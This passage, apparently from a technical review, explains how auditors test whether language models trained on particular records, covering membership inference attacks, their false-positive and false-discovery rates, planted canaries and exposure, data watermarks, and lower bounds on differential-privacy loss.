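
With thresholds set on the target's own data, precision was 100% throughout. But each target had only about 25,000 non-members, so a single false positive would have meant a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.004%. Aiming for 0.001% therefore meant setting the threshold above every non-member's score. Finding no false positives among 25,000 non-members rules out, with 95% confidence, only FPRs above about 0.012%.

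The precision figures in the table are averages over 256 targets, and precision for some targets is much lower. For the regularised models, the standard deviation of the achieved FPR was 0.466%, fourteen times its mean. One model with an FPR of about 7.5%, among 255 with almost no false positives, would produce similar figures. If 1% of the tested records were members, pooling the flagged records from all 256 models would give a precision of about 6% instead of 66.5%. An outsider with one target cannot tell whether it is one of those with low precision.

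A simpler version of LiRA was more reliable here. It uses one width for all the bell curves instead of estimating a width for each record. On the regularised models, it raised the TPR to 0.64% and the precision at a 1% base rate to 80%.

Jebreel and colleagues tested only image and tabular classifiers, so applying their results to sequence models is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because thresholds transferred worst where members and non-members had similar scores, and one-epoch pre-training of language models also produces similar scores for the two groups. However, Jebreel and colleagues caution that large generative models may behave differently.

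### Non-members that resemble members

A threshold can also fail on the model it was set on if the non-members tested differ from those used to set it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor presents records that a company supposedly trained on. The company responds with non-members that closely resemble them, and the attack flags many of those too. In their experiments, the false positive rate on such look-alikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset.

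Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, found a similar problem in language models. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B and tested 200 news articles that had near-identical variants, such as versions of the same agency story run by different outlets. They set LiRA's thresholds for an FPR of 1% on models that had trained on neither the article nor its variants. When a model had trained on the variants but not on the article itself, LiRA flagged the article 99.7% of the time. Articles without variants stayed close to the intended rate. Paraphrases that shared little wording with the article caused far fewer errors, with an FPR of 10% against a target of 5%, so the problem comes mainly from shared wording.

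A few near-duplicates are enough to make an audit unreliable. If 5% of the tested non-members have a variant in the training data, the overall FPR rises from 1% to about 5.9% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99.7%).

Whether these are errors depends on the claim being tested. If near-duplicates count as members, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose, LiRA flagged the articles correctly. A positive result is then good evidence that the model trained on some version of the text, but poor evidence that the developer took it from a particular publisher's website.

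### Whether a second audit would flag the same records

An audit's finding that a record was in the training data is weaker evidence if repeating the audit would flag different records. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the target model and the auditor's data fixed and rebuilt each attack with new random seeds. They measured the overlap between two versions of an attack as the number of training records both correctly identified, divided by the number at least one did. This overlap averaged less than 0.4 at a false positive rate of 10%. At a rate of 0.1%, most attacks had fewer than ten training records that every version identified. Two auditors using the same method and data could therefore identify largely different people.

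Counting a record as a member only when every version of an attack flags it makes positive results more reliable. Using this rule, Wang and colleagues found that LiRA and two other attacks exceeded 95% precision in a pool where half of the records were members. Most of the gain came from the first six versions. But six versions require six sets of reference models, and Jebreel and colleagues took 29 hours to train one set of 256 small image classifiers. The rule also misses more members than a single version would.

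Agreement between versions doesn't correct an error they all share, such as the one caused by near-duplicates. An attack that only thresholds the loss involves no randomness, so it flags the same records every time, including predictable text that wasn't in the training data.

Jebreel and colleagues ran their experiment on the regularised image models 12 times, retraining every model and changing only the random seeds. In each run, they listed every record that LiRA correctly identified as training data in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. They also ranked all 50,000 records by how much training on a record typically raised its LiRA score, and used the top of that ranking as an alternative list.

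| How they chose the records | Listed in all 12 runs | Listed in at least one run | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at an FPR of 0.001% | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| Top 2.24% of the ranking | 368 | 2,280 | 16.1% |
| Threshold at an FPR of 0.1% | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |
| Top 10.38% of the ranking | 2,749 | 8,101 | 33.9% |

The full rankings were much steadier than any of these lists, with an average correlation of 0.835 between runs. About 70% of the records that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 3%, so small changes in score moved many records across the cut-off. A developer can reasonably use such a ranking to decide which records need protection, if it takes a generous share from the top, but the ranking is a poor basis for naming individuals. Each trained model may expose different records, so the instability doesn't mean that they are safe.

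There is less evidence on repeatability for language models, but it supports the same conclusion. Hayes and colleagues, who had found that some verdicts were like coin flips when they retrained one model 127 times, also estimated the probability that LiRA would detect each member across different models. For many members, this was close to 50%, with an average standard deviation of 0.143, so a new seed or a new target could easily reverse the verdict. When they repeated another experiment 16 times, the TPR varied most for the larger models and at the lowest FPRs, which are the conditions under which an accusation against a commercial model would have to hold up.

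*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of membership attacks on language models, uses a single random seed. It explains that most of its attacks involve no randomness, and that the papers that introduced the others don't report results for several seeds either, because repeated runs require too many resources. An attack without randomness will return the same result every time it is run on one finished model, but the result might change if the developer retrained the model on the same data.

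### Testing thousands of records

Testing more records brings more false accusations. If an attack has an FPR of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation among n non-members is

1 − 0.99^n

If an auditor tests each record at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one non-member is 63% for 100 non-members and almost 100% for 1,000, where the auditor should expect about ten false positives. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance by dividing the acceptable risk among the tests. To keep it below 5% across 10,000 records, the auditor would have to test each one at an FPR of 0.0005%. Setting a score threshold for that rate from data takes about 200,000 known non-members, and few members would score above it.

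Auditors who can tolerate some errors can control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead, which is the expected share of non-members among the flagged records. They start by giving each record a p-value, which measures how unusual its score would be for a non-member:

p = (1 + number of control records that score at least as high) / (1 + number of control records)

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. For a target FDR of q, it finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most (r/m) × q, and flags the first r records. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 letters with a target of 10%, and the 50th p-value is 0.005. This equals the limit of 50/1,000 × 10%, so the auditor can flag those 50 letters. Even if all 1,000 letters were non-members, only about five would have p-values that low by chance, and five is 10% of 50. If fewer of the letters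 are members, fewer p-values are small and the cut-off becomes stricter, so the auditor doesn't need to know the base rate.

*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) controls the false discovery rate in membership attacks. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues developed a version for language models that estimates the share of members and relaxes the cut-off accordingly. On a benchmark of Wikipedia passages with a target of 5%, its actual error rate was 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. But it can identify very few members. In one test with a 20-billion-parameter model and a target of 10%, it found 1.65% of them, up from 0.46% without the relaxed cut-off.

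The FDR is an average over many hypothetical audits, and an audit that flags nothing counts as having no errors. If none of the tested letters were in the training data, every flagged letter would be an error, and a 10% target would only ensure that no more than one audit in ten, on average, flagged any. A court with one list therefore cannot assume that each letter on it has a 90% chance of having been in the training data. The letters nearest the cut-off are also more doubtful than those at the top.

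### An audit of medical questions and answers

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) extends this approach to whole documents and collections. The method splits a long document into chunks and computes several scores for each, such as its loss and the probability of its least predictable tokens. It combines these scores using weights fitted on documents whose membership the auditor knows, then converts each chunk's combined score into a p-value. The document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks, where π is now the usual 3.14. A chunk with a p-value of 0.001 adds about 318 to the sum being averaged and one with a p-value of 0.5 adds nothing, so a single memorised passage can stand out in a long document. The auditor compares the document's score with those of separate control documents to get its final p-value,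 and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

For the medical experiment, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for two epochs on 89,732 records from HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with answers. Other records from the collection served as non-members. They repeatedly drew sets of 30 to 100 records and tried to list the members at a target FDR of 10%. They ran similar tests on synthetic web text that they had used for fine-tuning, and on scientific papers from a model's pre-training data.

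| Training data | TPR at an FPR of 1% | Share of members listed when half are members |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, fine-tuned for 2 epochs | 53.5% | About 75% |
| Synthetic text, fine-tuned for 10 epochs | 15.2% | Less than a third |
| Scientific papers, pre-training | 15.6% | Less than 10% |

In these tests, the actual FDR stayed below 10%. The medical result is strong for an attack whose only reference model is the original Llama model, although the auditor also needs some records whose membership is known. For the scientific papers, showing that a collection contained members was much easier than identifying them. When half of the papers in a collection were members, a test comparing the collection's scores as a whole with those of the controls was positive for about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100.

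The FDR guarantee requires the control records to score like the non-members under test. Niu and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of answer lengths among the medical controls. When the controls contained a larger share of long answers, the procedure found more members but also made more errors, and the FDR exceeded 10% when one record in ten was a member. Non-members with long answers presumably tend to score lower, which would make non-members with short answers look like members by comparison.

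The failure appeared at a low base rate for a reason. Niu and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most

share of non-members × q + δ

where δ measures how far the scores depart from the ideal in which controls and tested non-members are interchangeable. With a target of 10% and half of the records members, the first term is 5%, which leaves five percentage points for a mismatch. When only one record in ten is a member, the first term is 9% and leaves one. An auditor who knows that answer length matters can choose controls with the same mix of lengths, but topic, date and source can affect the score in the same way.

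## Planting canaries in the training data

An auditor who chooses control records after training cannot be sure that they match the training records in everything that affects the score. A developer can avoid this problem by planting canaries before training. Suppose a hospital adds an invented letter to its training data with the sentence "The access code is 4071", having drawn the four digits at random. After training, an auditor compares the probability the model assigns to 4071 with those it assigns to the other 9,999 codes in the same sentence. These alternatives match the true code in length, topic, date and source, and the hospital was just as likely to plant any of them. If 4071 ranks near the top, either the model learned it from the letter or the hospital happened to draw a code that the model would have ranked highly anyway, and the auditor can calculate the chance of such a draw.

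Carlini, Liu and colleagues developed this method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). In one experiment, they planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Out of a billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave the planted one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit.

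### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues express the result as exposure:

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true secret)

The candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability has rank 1. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of candidates an attacker would have to try to reach the secret. A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, so its maximum exposure is log2 10,000, or about 13.29.

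| Rank of the true code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high if the model never saw the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.97 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

An exposure of 0 means that the model ranked the true secret last. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies exposure to models that predict people's movements, describes this score as no memorisation, but the median score without memorisation is 1. One unmemorised code in 16 would score 4 or higher, so a single canary with an exposure of 4 is weak evidence of memorisation, while a median of 4 across 64 canaries is strong evidence because half of them would almost never score that high by chance.

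The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so an auditor can't directly compare the exposure of a four-digit code with that of a nine-digit one. If there are too many candidates to score, the auditor can score a random sample, but the sample size then sets the maximum. Ranking first among 20,000 sampled codes gives an exposure of 14.29, even if the full list contains trillions.

High exposure doesn't guarantee that a model will output the secret. In the nine-digit experiment, the planted number ranked first among the candidates, but greedy decoding would have missed it because the number began with 2 and the model's most probable first digit was 0. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by planting random phrases between one and 10,000 times among billions of word sequences. The rarest phrases showed no sign of memorisation.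 Even the phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which placed it in the top thousandth of candidates but was too low for their extraction methods to recover it.

### A false-positive rate without reference models

Suppose an auditor reports a canary as memorised whenever it ranks in the top k of M candidates. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, prove that the false-positive rate is then at most k/M. The argument has four steps:

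1. Take any finished model that never saw the canary. Its losses put the M candidates in a fixed order.
2. At most k candidates can rank in the top k. If several tie, the auditor gives them all the worst rank in the tie, so there may be fewer.
3. The true canary is equally likely to be any of the M candidates, whichever model this is. The chance that it is one of those in the top k is therefore at most k/M.
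4. Since this holds for every such model, it also holds on average over all the models that training could have produced.

With 10,000 codes and k = 100, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The auditor doesn't have to score every candidate. They can instead draw 999 fresh codes at random and rank the true code among them. This gives M = 1,000, and the same proof applies.

The proof assumes that the owner chose the canary uniformly at random from the candidates, and that the choice was independent of the model and the rest of its training data. The second assumption ensures that a model that never trained on the canary contains no information about which candidate the owner picked.

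No other membership test described so far gives an outsider this guarantee for a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an article that, by chance, half of all models would predict well without having trained on it. A test that flags low loss would be wrong about this article half the time. If models predict all the other unseen articles poorly, an auditor would measure a false-positive rate of zero on those and miss the error. To find it, the auditor would have to retrain the model many times without the article. In the rank test, the randomness comes from the draw of the canary, which the owner controls, so no retraining is necessary.

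Ordinary documents rarely satisfy both assumptions. A newspaper that compares a published article with its unpublished drafts didn't choose the final version at random, and a model may assign a higher probability to more polished text even without having trained on it. Even a random choice can fail the independence assumption once people have read the result. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had drawn the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and film reviews, but never on the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability. The researchers therefore suggest hiding a meaningless random string in a web page's code, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see or quote it.

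Another website may still copy the page along with its canary, so a positive result doesn't show which site the developer took the text from. The same problem arises with near-duplicate news articles.

### Watermarks for data owners

A data watermark is a random pattern that an owner adds to a whole collection before publishing it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested two kinds. One appends the same random string to every document. The other replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Readers can't see the substitution, but it changes how the model splits the text into tokens. To test a model, the owner compares its loss on the published watermark with its loss on many watermarks that the same procedure could have produced.

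In experiments on small models trained on 100 million tokens, longer strings and strings that appeared in more documents were easier to detect, although marking more than about 200 documents helped little. When several owners used lookalike letters, their watermarks interfered with one another and became harder to detect. Random strings had almost no such problem. More training data also weakened a watermark, unless the model grew too.

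Wei and colleagues also tested the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM without planting anything. Its training data included hashes, random-looking strings that programmers use to identify files, and each can be compared with a fresh random string of the same format. They could reliably detect hashes that had occurred at least 90 times. A publisher with thousands of articles could easily repeat a string that often, but a blogger with twenty posts probably could not.

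Some watermarks also work when the auditor sees only generated text. The owner rewrites the documents to use words or word pairs from a secret random list more often, then checks whether the model also uses them more often. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026), the test counts how many of the secret word pairs show an unusual shift in the model's output and compares this count with those for other pairs the owner could have picked. The guarantee against false positives holds for any model and decoding rule, provided the model is independent of the secret list.

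For a watermark like this, the proof is better evidence than a small experiment. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports that its watermark test gave no p-value below 0.10 on 12 combinations of models and datasets where the model had not trained on the watermarked text. This is only weak evidence that false positives are rare, because a test with a 5% false positive rate would also produce none in 12 trials more than half the time.

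Owners have less control over whether their watermark survives. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that developers can train crawlers to discard random strings unrelated to the surrounding text. Planting strings also doesn't help with a model that already exists. They propose using strings that already occur in training data, such as hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses.

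### Making canaries easier to detect

The rank test limits false positives, but the auditor can still miss memorisation if the model barely learns the canary. Google and other developers have planted random tokens as canaries and concluded that their models memorise little. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that such canaries systematically underestimate leakage, because they are not the sequences a model is most likely to memorise.

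They built canaries by adding one secret token to the end of an ordinary passage, and fine-tuned models on a dataset of conversations so that each model saw each canary about once. A simple loss threshold then had to separate planted canaries from similar ones that they had left out. They chose the secret token in five ways. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the results were:

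| Secret token | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 4.2% |
| Least likely to come next, according to the model | 7.2% |
| Among the rarest in the dataset | 15.0% |
| Unlikely to follow the token before it (bigram canary) | 19.2% |
| New to the vocabulary and used only in canaries | 49.6% |

New tokens work well because a model stores a separate list of numbers for each token, and the list for a new token starts untrained. Even one appearance can make a visible difference. The advantage varies between models and was small on Pythia-1.4B, where new tokens reached 43.0% and random tokens 40.6%.

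The results also depend on how the training loss is computed. In the experiments above, Panda and colleagues computed the loss only on the secret, which is common in fine-tuning. When they computed it on the whole sequence, as in pre-training, the true-positive rate for random canaries in GPT-2 XL fell from 42.0% to 1.0% on another dataset, which is no better than guessing. The rate for new-token canaries fell from 65.4% to 33.2%. A developer who had planted only random canaries would have found no sign of memorisation, even though new-token canaries would still have revealed it.

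### Canaries written at high temperature

A new token can't occur in a real email, so it is a poor substitute for real email text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write the canaries. They raise its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks improbable tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and as the temperature rises, its choices approach a uniform draw from the vocabulary.

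They prompted Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, for a realistic email from inside an American energy company around 2000. At a temperature of 0.8, it produced a plausible note about a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0, it began with a normal greeting and drifted into unrelated words in several alphabets. They then fine-tuned the same model on about 465,000 emails from the energy company Enron, replacing some of them with 3,000 canaries and keeping another 3,000 as controls. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which reduces the computation needed by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

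Mitchell and colleagues used the tuned-minus-pretrained score described earlier. With ten copies of each canary, it perfectly separated planted high-temperature canaries from the controls. It separated random-token canaries less well unless each appeared 30 times. They attribute this to LoRA's limited capacity, which makes it hard to learn text too different from what the model has already learned. In a smaller Gemma model, the best canary temperature rose with the number of added weights, and when they trained all the weights, the model learned random tokens too.

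The best canary also depends on the attack. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten, temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best. As with LiRA earlier, the sequences that are easiest to detect are not necessarily the easiest to extract. An audit that uses one set of canaries for both attacks may understate one of the risks.

### Tracing canaries through synthetic data

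Some developers keep a fine-tuned model private and release only text it generates. To audit such text, Mitchell and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on those emails and checked whether this auxiliary model assigned higher probability to the planted canaries than to the controls. The auxiliary model can combine many small traces, such as certain words or topics appearing slightly more often, even if no synthetic email repeats a canary.

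| Canary, planted ten times | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|
| Written at a temperature of 2.0 | 32.7% |
| Written at a temperature of 0.8 | 17.2% |
| Real Enron emails | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 2.4% |

An earlier method, which only counts pairs of adjacent tokens in the synthetic data, found less than 2% of the canaries in each of these rows. Releasing synthetic text instead of the model therefore reduces the risk considerably but doesn't remove it. Detection depends heavily on the number of copies. With three copies of each canary instead of ten, the auxiliary model detected only 2.4% of those written at a temperature of 2.0 and 2.8% of those written at 0.8. A person whose details occur in one email is probably much harder to trace this way than the table suggests. The audit also requires another fine-tuning run, which is practical for a small dataset but may not be for a large one.

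### Whether the model can see the secret

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how far an audit's result depends on the way the auditor plants the canaries. They fine-tuned models on pairs of inputs and replies, and planted examples whose reply contained a secret code. In one task, the input was a rough draft of an email, and the reply was a polished version ending with the sender's name and a four-digit code. They computed the training loss only on the reply. The input contained the code, an encoded version of it, or "[redacted]" in its place. After training, they hid the code from the input and measured exposure.

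Models memorised the code when it was redacted from the training input, but hardly at all when it was visible. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained to sort banking questions, reached the maximum median exposure of 13.29 after each redacted canary had appeared 16 times. With the code visible, the median was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. Qwen3-14B, trained on a set of financial questions, reached a median of only 0.87 after each visible code had appeared 512 times. The same pattern appeared in models that read codes from screenshots.

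The models trained on visible codes had learned to copy. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the new code every time. An auditor who leaves the secret in the prompt will therefore count copying as memorisation. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake by training on visible codes, finding low exposure, and assuming that the model is equally safe with secrets it has to supply itself. For example, a hospital might fine-tune one model to summarise letters and another to write full letters from brief notes. The first model's input already contains the patient's address, but the second may have to predict the address from the patient's name, which is much closer to the redacted case.

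Codes encoded as binary numbers, or with a cipher that turned digits into names of fruit, mostly gave results between those for visible and redacted codes. In the email task, models trained on redacted codes could recite all 64 codes after 64 appearances, while models trained on visible or encoded codes could recite none when the code was missing from the input.

After 64 appearances of each trained code, two Qwen3 models recovered every one from its binary version, but neither recovered any of 256 new codes in full. They often got the first digit of a new code right, so they had learned part of the decoding rule, but they seem to have relied on memorised pairs of binary numbers and codes. A test that removes the whole code from the input would miss much of this memorisation, because it also removes the cue.

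### Repetition, timing and other canaries

More appearances raised exposure in every task, but the number needed to reach the maximum varied widely. In the email task, the median exposure for Qwen3-1.7B was about 4 after eight appearances and reached the maximum after around 16. On the financial questions, exposure for Qwen3-14B was only 2.46 after 16 appearances and was at the maximum after 32. There is therefore no general number of repetitions below which a record is safe.

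When a canary appears in training also matters, and the effect depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues included each canary eight times in GPT-OSS-20B's training data, in the first, middle or last fifth of training. They compared a constant learning rate with one that shrinks towards zero along a cosine curve, a common schedule.

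| When the canary appeared | Median exposure, constant rate | Median exposure, shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

When the learning rate is constant, the model seems to forget early canaries as training continues, but when the rate shrinks, late canaries barely change the model. An audit that plants all its canaries near the end of a run with a shrinking rate could therefore easily miss memorisation of earlier records. The spacing between a canary's appearances also affects exposure. In one model that reads screenshots, two appearances 125 training steps apart led to higher exposure than two 16 steps apart, even when the last one came at about the same time.

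Other canaries in the same run can also change the result. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on email canaries that each appeared twice, exposure stayed at chance level. When the run also contained canaries that appeared between four and 64 times, those seen twice had clearly raised exposure. On the financial questions, the median exposure of canaries seen four times rose from 1.07 to the maximum of 13.29 when the run mixed repetition counts.

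The mixed runs also contained more canary examples in total, 2,720 compared with 128 in the financial task, so this comparison can't show whether the higher repetition of the other canaries was responsible. A separate experiment kept the examples the same and changed only their order. Qwen3-4B trained on 64 canaries whose last appearances came about 95% of the way through training, and on another 64 that finished either just before or just after them. For 86% of the first group, exposure was higher when the other canaries finished first rather than second, with a median increase of 4.77. The other canaries therefore affect exposure even when the total number of canaries is fixed.

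It is unclear why. Perhaps the earlier canaries teach the model to connect a sender with an arbitrary code, which makes the next connection easier to learn. Or the later ones may overwrite what it has learned. In a single run, replacing the repeated companions with 512 canaries that each appeared once did not raise exposure, which suggests seeing the format is not enough by itself to raise it.

Auditors often plant some canaries once, some ten times and some a hundred times in the same run, then report how exposure rises with repetition. The exposure measured for canaries planted once may depend on the ones planted a hundred times, and the real training data may contain nothing like those heavily repeated canaries. Training a separate model for each number of repetitions would be safer, but it takes more compute. The limit on false positives still holds in a mixed run if the auditor draws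 each code independently, because a code the model was not trained on is no more likely to score highly than any other such code.

### From canaries to real records

The choice between planting the most memorable canaries and the most realistic ones depends on what the auditor wants to know. Panda and colleagues favour memorable ones. People who try to extract training data look for whatever is easiest to extract, so an audit that plants ordinary or random sequences can miss the records most at risk. Differential privacy also guarantees protection for every record, however unusual, so an auditor testing that guarantee may plant the strangest record the rules allow. The auditor can then use correct guesses about which canaries were in the training data to calculate a lower bound on ε.

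A new-token canary does not indicate how likely a model is to reveal a patient's address. A hospital deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk to records like its own, and Mitchell and colleagues note that canaries more like the private data may better reassure the people whose data was used. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended unusual canaries for estimating the worst case and typical ones for the average case.

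Canaries made of random tokens can be harder to detect than both real data and other artificial canaries. In the synthetic-data audit, the attack detected 2.4% of random canaries, compared with 12.3% of real emails and 32.7% of the best artificial canaries. Planting only random tokens would therefore have led a developer to underestimate the risk to the emails, and planting only the best artificial canaries would have led to an overestimate. The real emails were not quite typical, though, because Mitchell and colleagues had selected ones that differed from every other email in the collection and planted each ten times. The result also comes from one dataset and one method of fine-tuning.

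Schwarzschild and colleagues leave open which canaries best represent natural records, and say that their results do not directly calibrate the risk of extracting private records. A code used as a canary has a fixed format and a complete list of alternatives, while a diagnosis in a real letter may be partly predictable from the rest of the letter and may appear elsewhere in different words. A low result would be reassuring only if the canaries were at least as easy to memorise as the most exposed real records under the same training conditions, and none of these experiments establishes that they are.

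A developer can get closer by running the same test on real records. Before training, it can set aside a random half of a few thousand letters as controls for the half it trains on. Random selection removes any systematic difference between the two halves, as it does for canaries, although letters have no list of equally likely alternatives to rank. The test only covers letters at their natural rate of repetition. Artificial canaries are better for testing the effect of repetition, because planting ten copies of a real patient's letter would put that patient at greater risk.

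## Turning attack success into a bound on privacy loss

An attack's measured true-positive and false-positive rates on randomly planted canaries give a lower bound on ε, which takes one line of algebra to compute. The harder problems are sampling error, the compute needed to train enough models to reduce it, and the auditor's freedom to pick a favourable threshold.

### The basic inequality

As noted earlier, an attack's TPR can be at most e^ε times its FPR under pure differential privacy, which means that δ = 0. Taking logarithms gives the lower bound:

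ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

The same inequality holds for average rates over many canaries, because it holds for each one.

In Panda and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the attack found 49.6% of the new-token canaries at an FPR of 1%, which implies that ε is at least ln 49.6, or about 3.9. With random-token canaries, it found 4.2%, which implies that ε is at least 1.4. Both results are lower bounds, so they are consistent. But a developer who had planted only random-token canaries, and read the bound as an estimate of ε, would have thought the same training much safer.

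A similar inequality applies to the models on which the attack does not flag the canary:

ε ≥ ln[(1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)]

This version is useful when an attack rarely misses a member but often flags non-members. With a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 50%, the first formula gives 0.7 and the second gives 3.9. An auditor can report the larger value. If δ is above zero, they subtract it from the numerator first, which makes little difference at a typical δ of 0.00001 unless the rates are tiny.

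### Sampling error and the ceiling it sets

The figures of 3.9 and 1.4 are point estimates, so they treat the measured rates as exact. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the auditor replaces the TPR with the lowest value reasonably consistent with the data, and the FPR with the highest. Most auditors calculate these values with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution. For example, if an attack flags 10 of 1,000 controls, the upper limit on the FPR is 1.83%, because at that rate the attack would flag 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each rate keeps the total below 5%.

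Here are the results for 1,000 planted canaries and 1,000 controls, treating all 2,000 as independent trials:

| Planted canaries flagged | Controls flagged | Point estimate of ε | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 496 | 10 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 42 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | Infinite | 5.6 |

The bound is finite even for the perfect attack in the last row. With a true FPR of 0.3%, the attack would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 1,000 controls, so the auditor can't rule out a rate that high. Even if the TPR were known to be 100%, the bound could not exceed ln(1,000/3), or about 5.8. Splitting the error allowance between the two rates lowers this to 5.6.

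*UniAud* (2025) describes the same limit for audits in general, where the number of observations caps the bound even when every guess is right. Ten times as many controls raise the ceiling by only ln 10, or about 2.3. To show that ε is at least 8, an auditor would need about 9,000 controls, no false positives and a perfect attack. When a bound is close to the ceiling, the true ε could therefore be much larger. A model trained without privacy protection might have an infinite ε, and an audit with 1,000 controls would still give a bound below 6.

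### Training many models

Canaries planted in the same model are not independent trials, because if a training run memorises more than usual, many of their scores rise together. *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation* (2024) notes that the scores of planted and held-out examples generally have to be independent for the formula to give a valid lower bound.

The traditional solution is to train a new model for each trial. The auditor fixes a dataset and one canary, then trains perhaps 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, using fresh random seeds. They attack each model once, count the errors and apply the formula. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) note in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that this method is asymptotically tight, meaning that with the right dataset, canary and attack, the bound approaches the true ε as the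 number of runs grows.

The method usually takes hundreds or thousands of runs. At the $1 million per run assumed earlier, 2,000 runs would cost $2 billion, so researchers use it mostly on small models. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports bounds with 99.9% confidence from 980,000 trained models, after a separate phase to choose the best attack configuration. The bounds still depended heavily on the dataset. When the proved ε was above 1, training on 100 examples gave bounds more than twice as strong as training on 60,000. An auditor who used only the larger dataset would have found a much wider gap between the proved ε and the attack's bound, and would not have known that the dataset was partly responsible.

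### Auditing in one run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to obtain a valid bound on privacy loss from many canaries in a single model.

1. Prepare a set of canaries and flip a fair coin for each. Include it in the training data on heads and leave it out on tails.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the ordinary training data.
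3. Score every canary, whether or not the model trained on it.
4. Guess "included" for a chosen number of the highest scores and "left out" for a chosen number of the lowest. Make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the guesses, r, and the correct guesses, v.
6. For each possible ε, calculate the probability of at least v successes in r independent trials that each succeed with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The lower bound is the largest ε for which this probability is at most 5%.

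The success probability in step 6 is the highest any attacker can achieve against an ε-private process. It is 50% at ε = 0, 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3. If an attacker guesses correctly more often than this, that is evidence that the true ε is higher.

The guesses all depend on the same model, so the binomial calculation needs a justification. Steinke and colleagues consider the coins one at a time, holding fixed the finished model and the results of the earlier coins. The next coin was equally likely to land either way, and differential privacy allows the model to be at most e^ε times as probable under one result as under the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the guess is right are therefore at most e^ε to 1. This holds whatever the earlier results were, so the total number of correct guesses cannot systematically exceed the number from r independent guesses at the maximum success rate.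 The scores can be correlated to any degree, provided that the coin flips are independent.

Suppose the auditor makes one guess about each of 1,000 canaries and gets 600 right. The point estimate of ε is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A success rate of 57.4% would produce 600 or more correct guesses about 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound on ε is ln(0.574/0.426), or about 0.3. If ε were 0.2, the maximum success rate would be 55%, and 600 correct guesses would be very unlikely.

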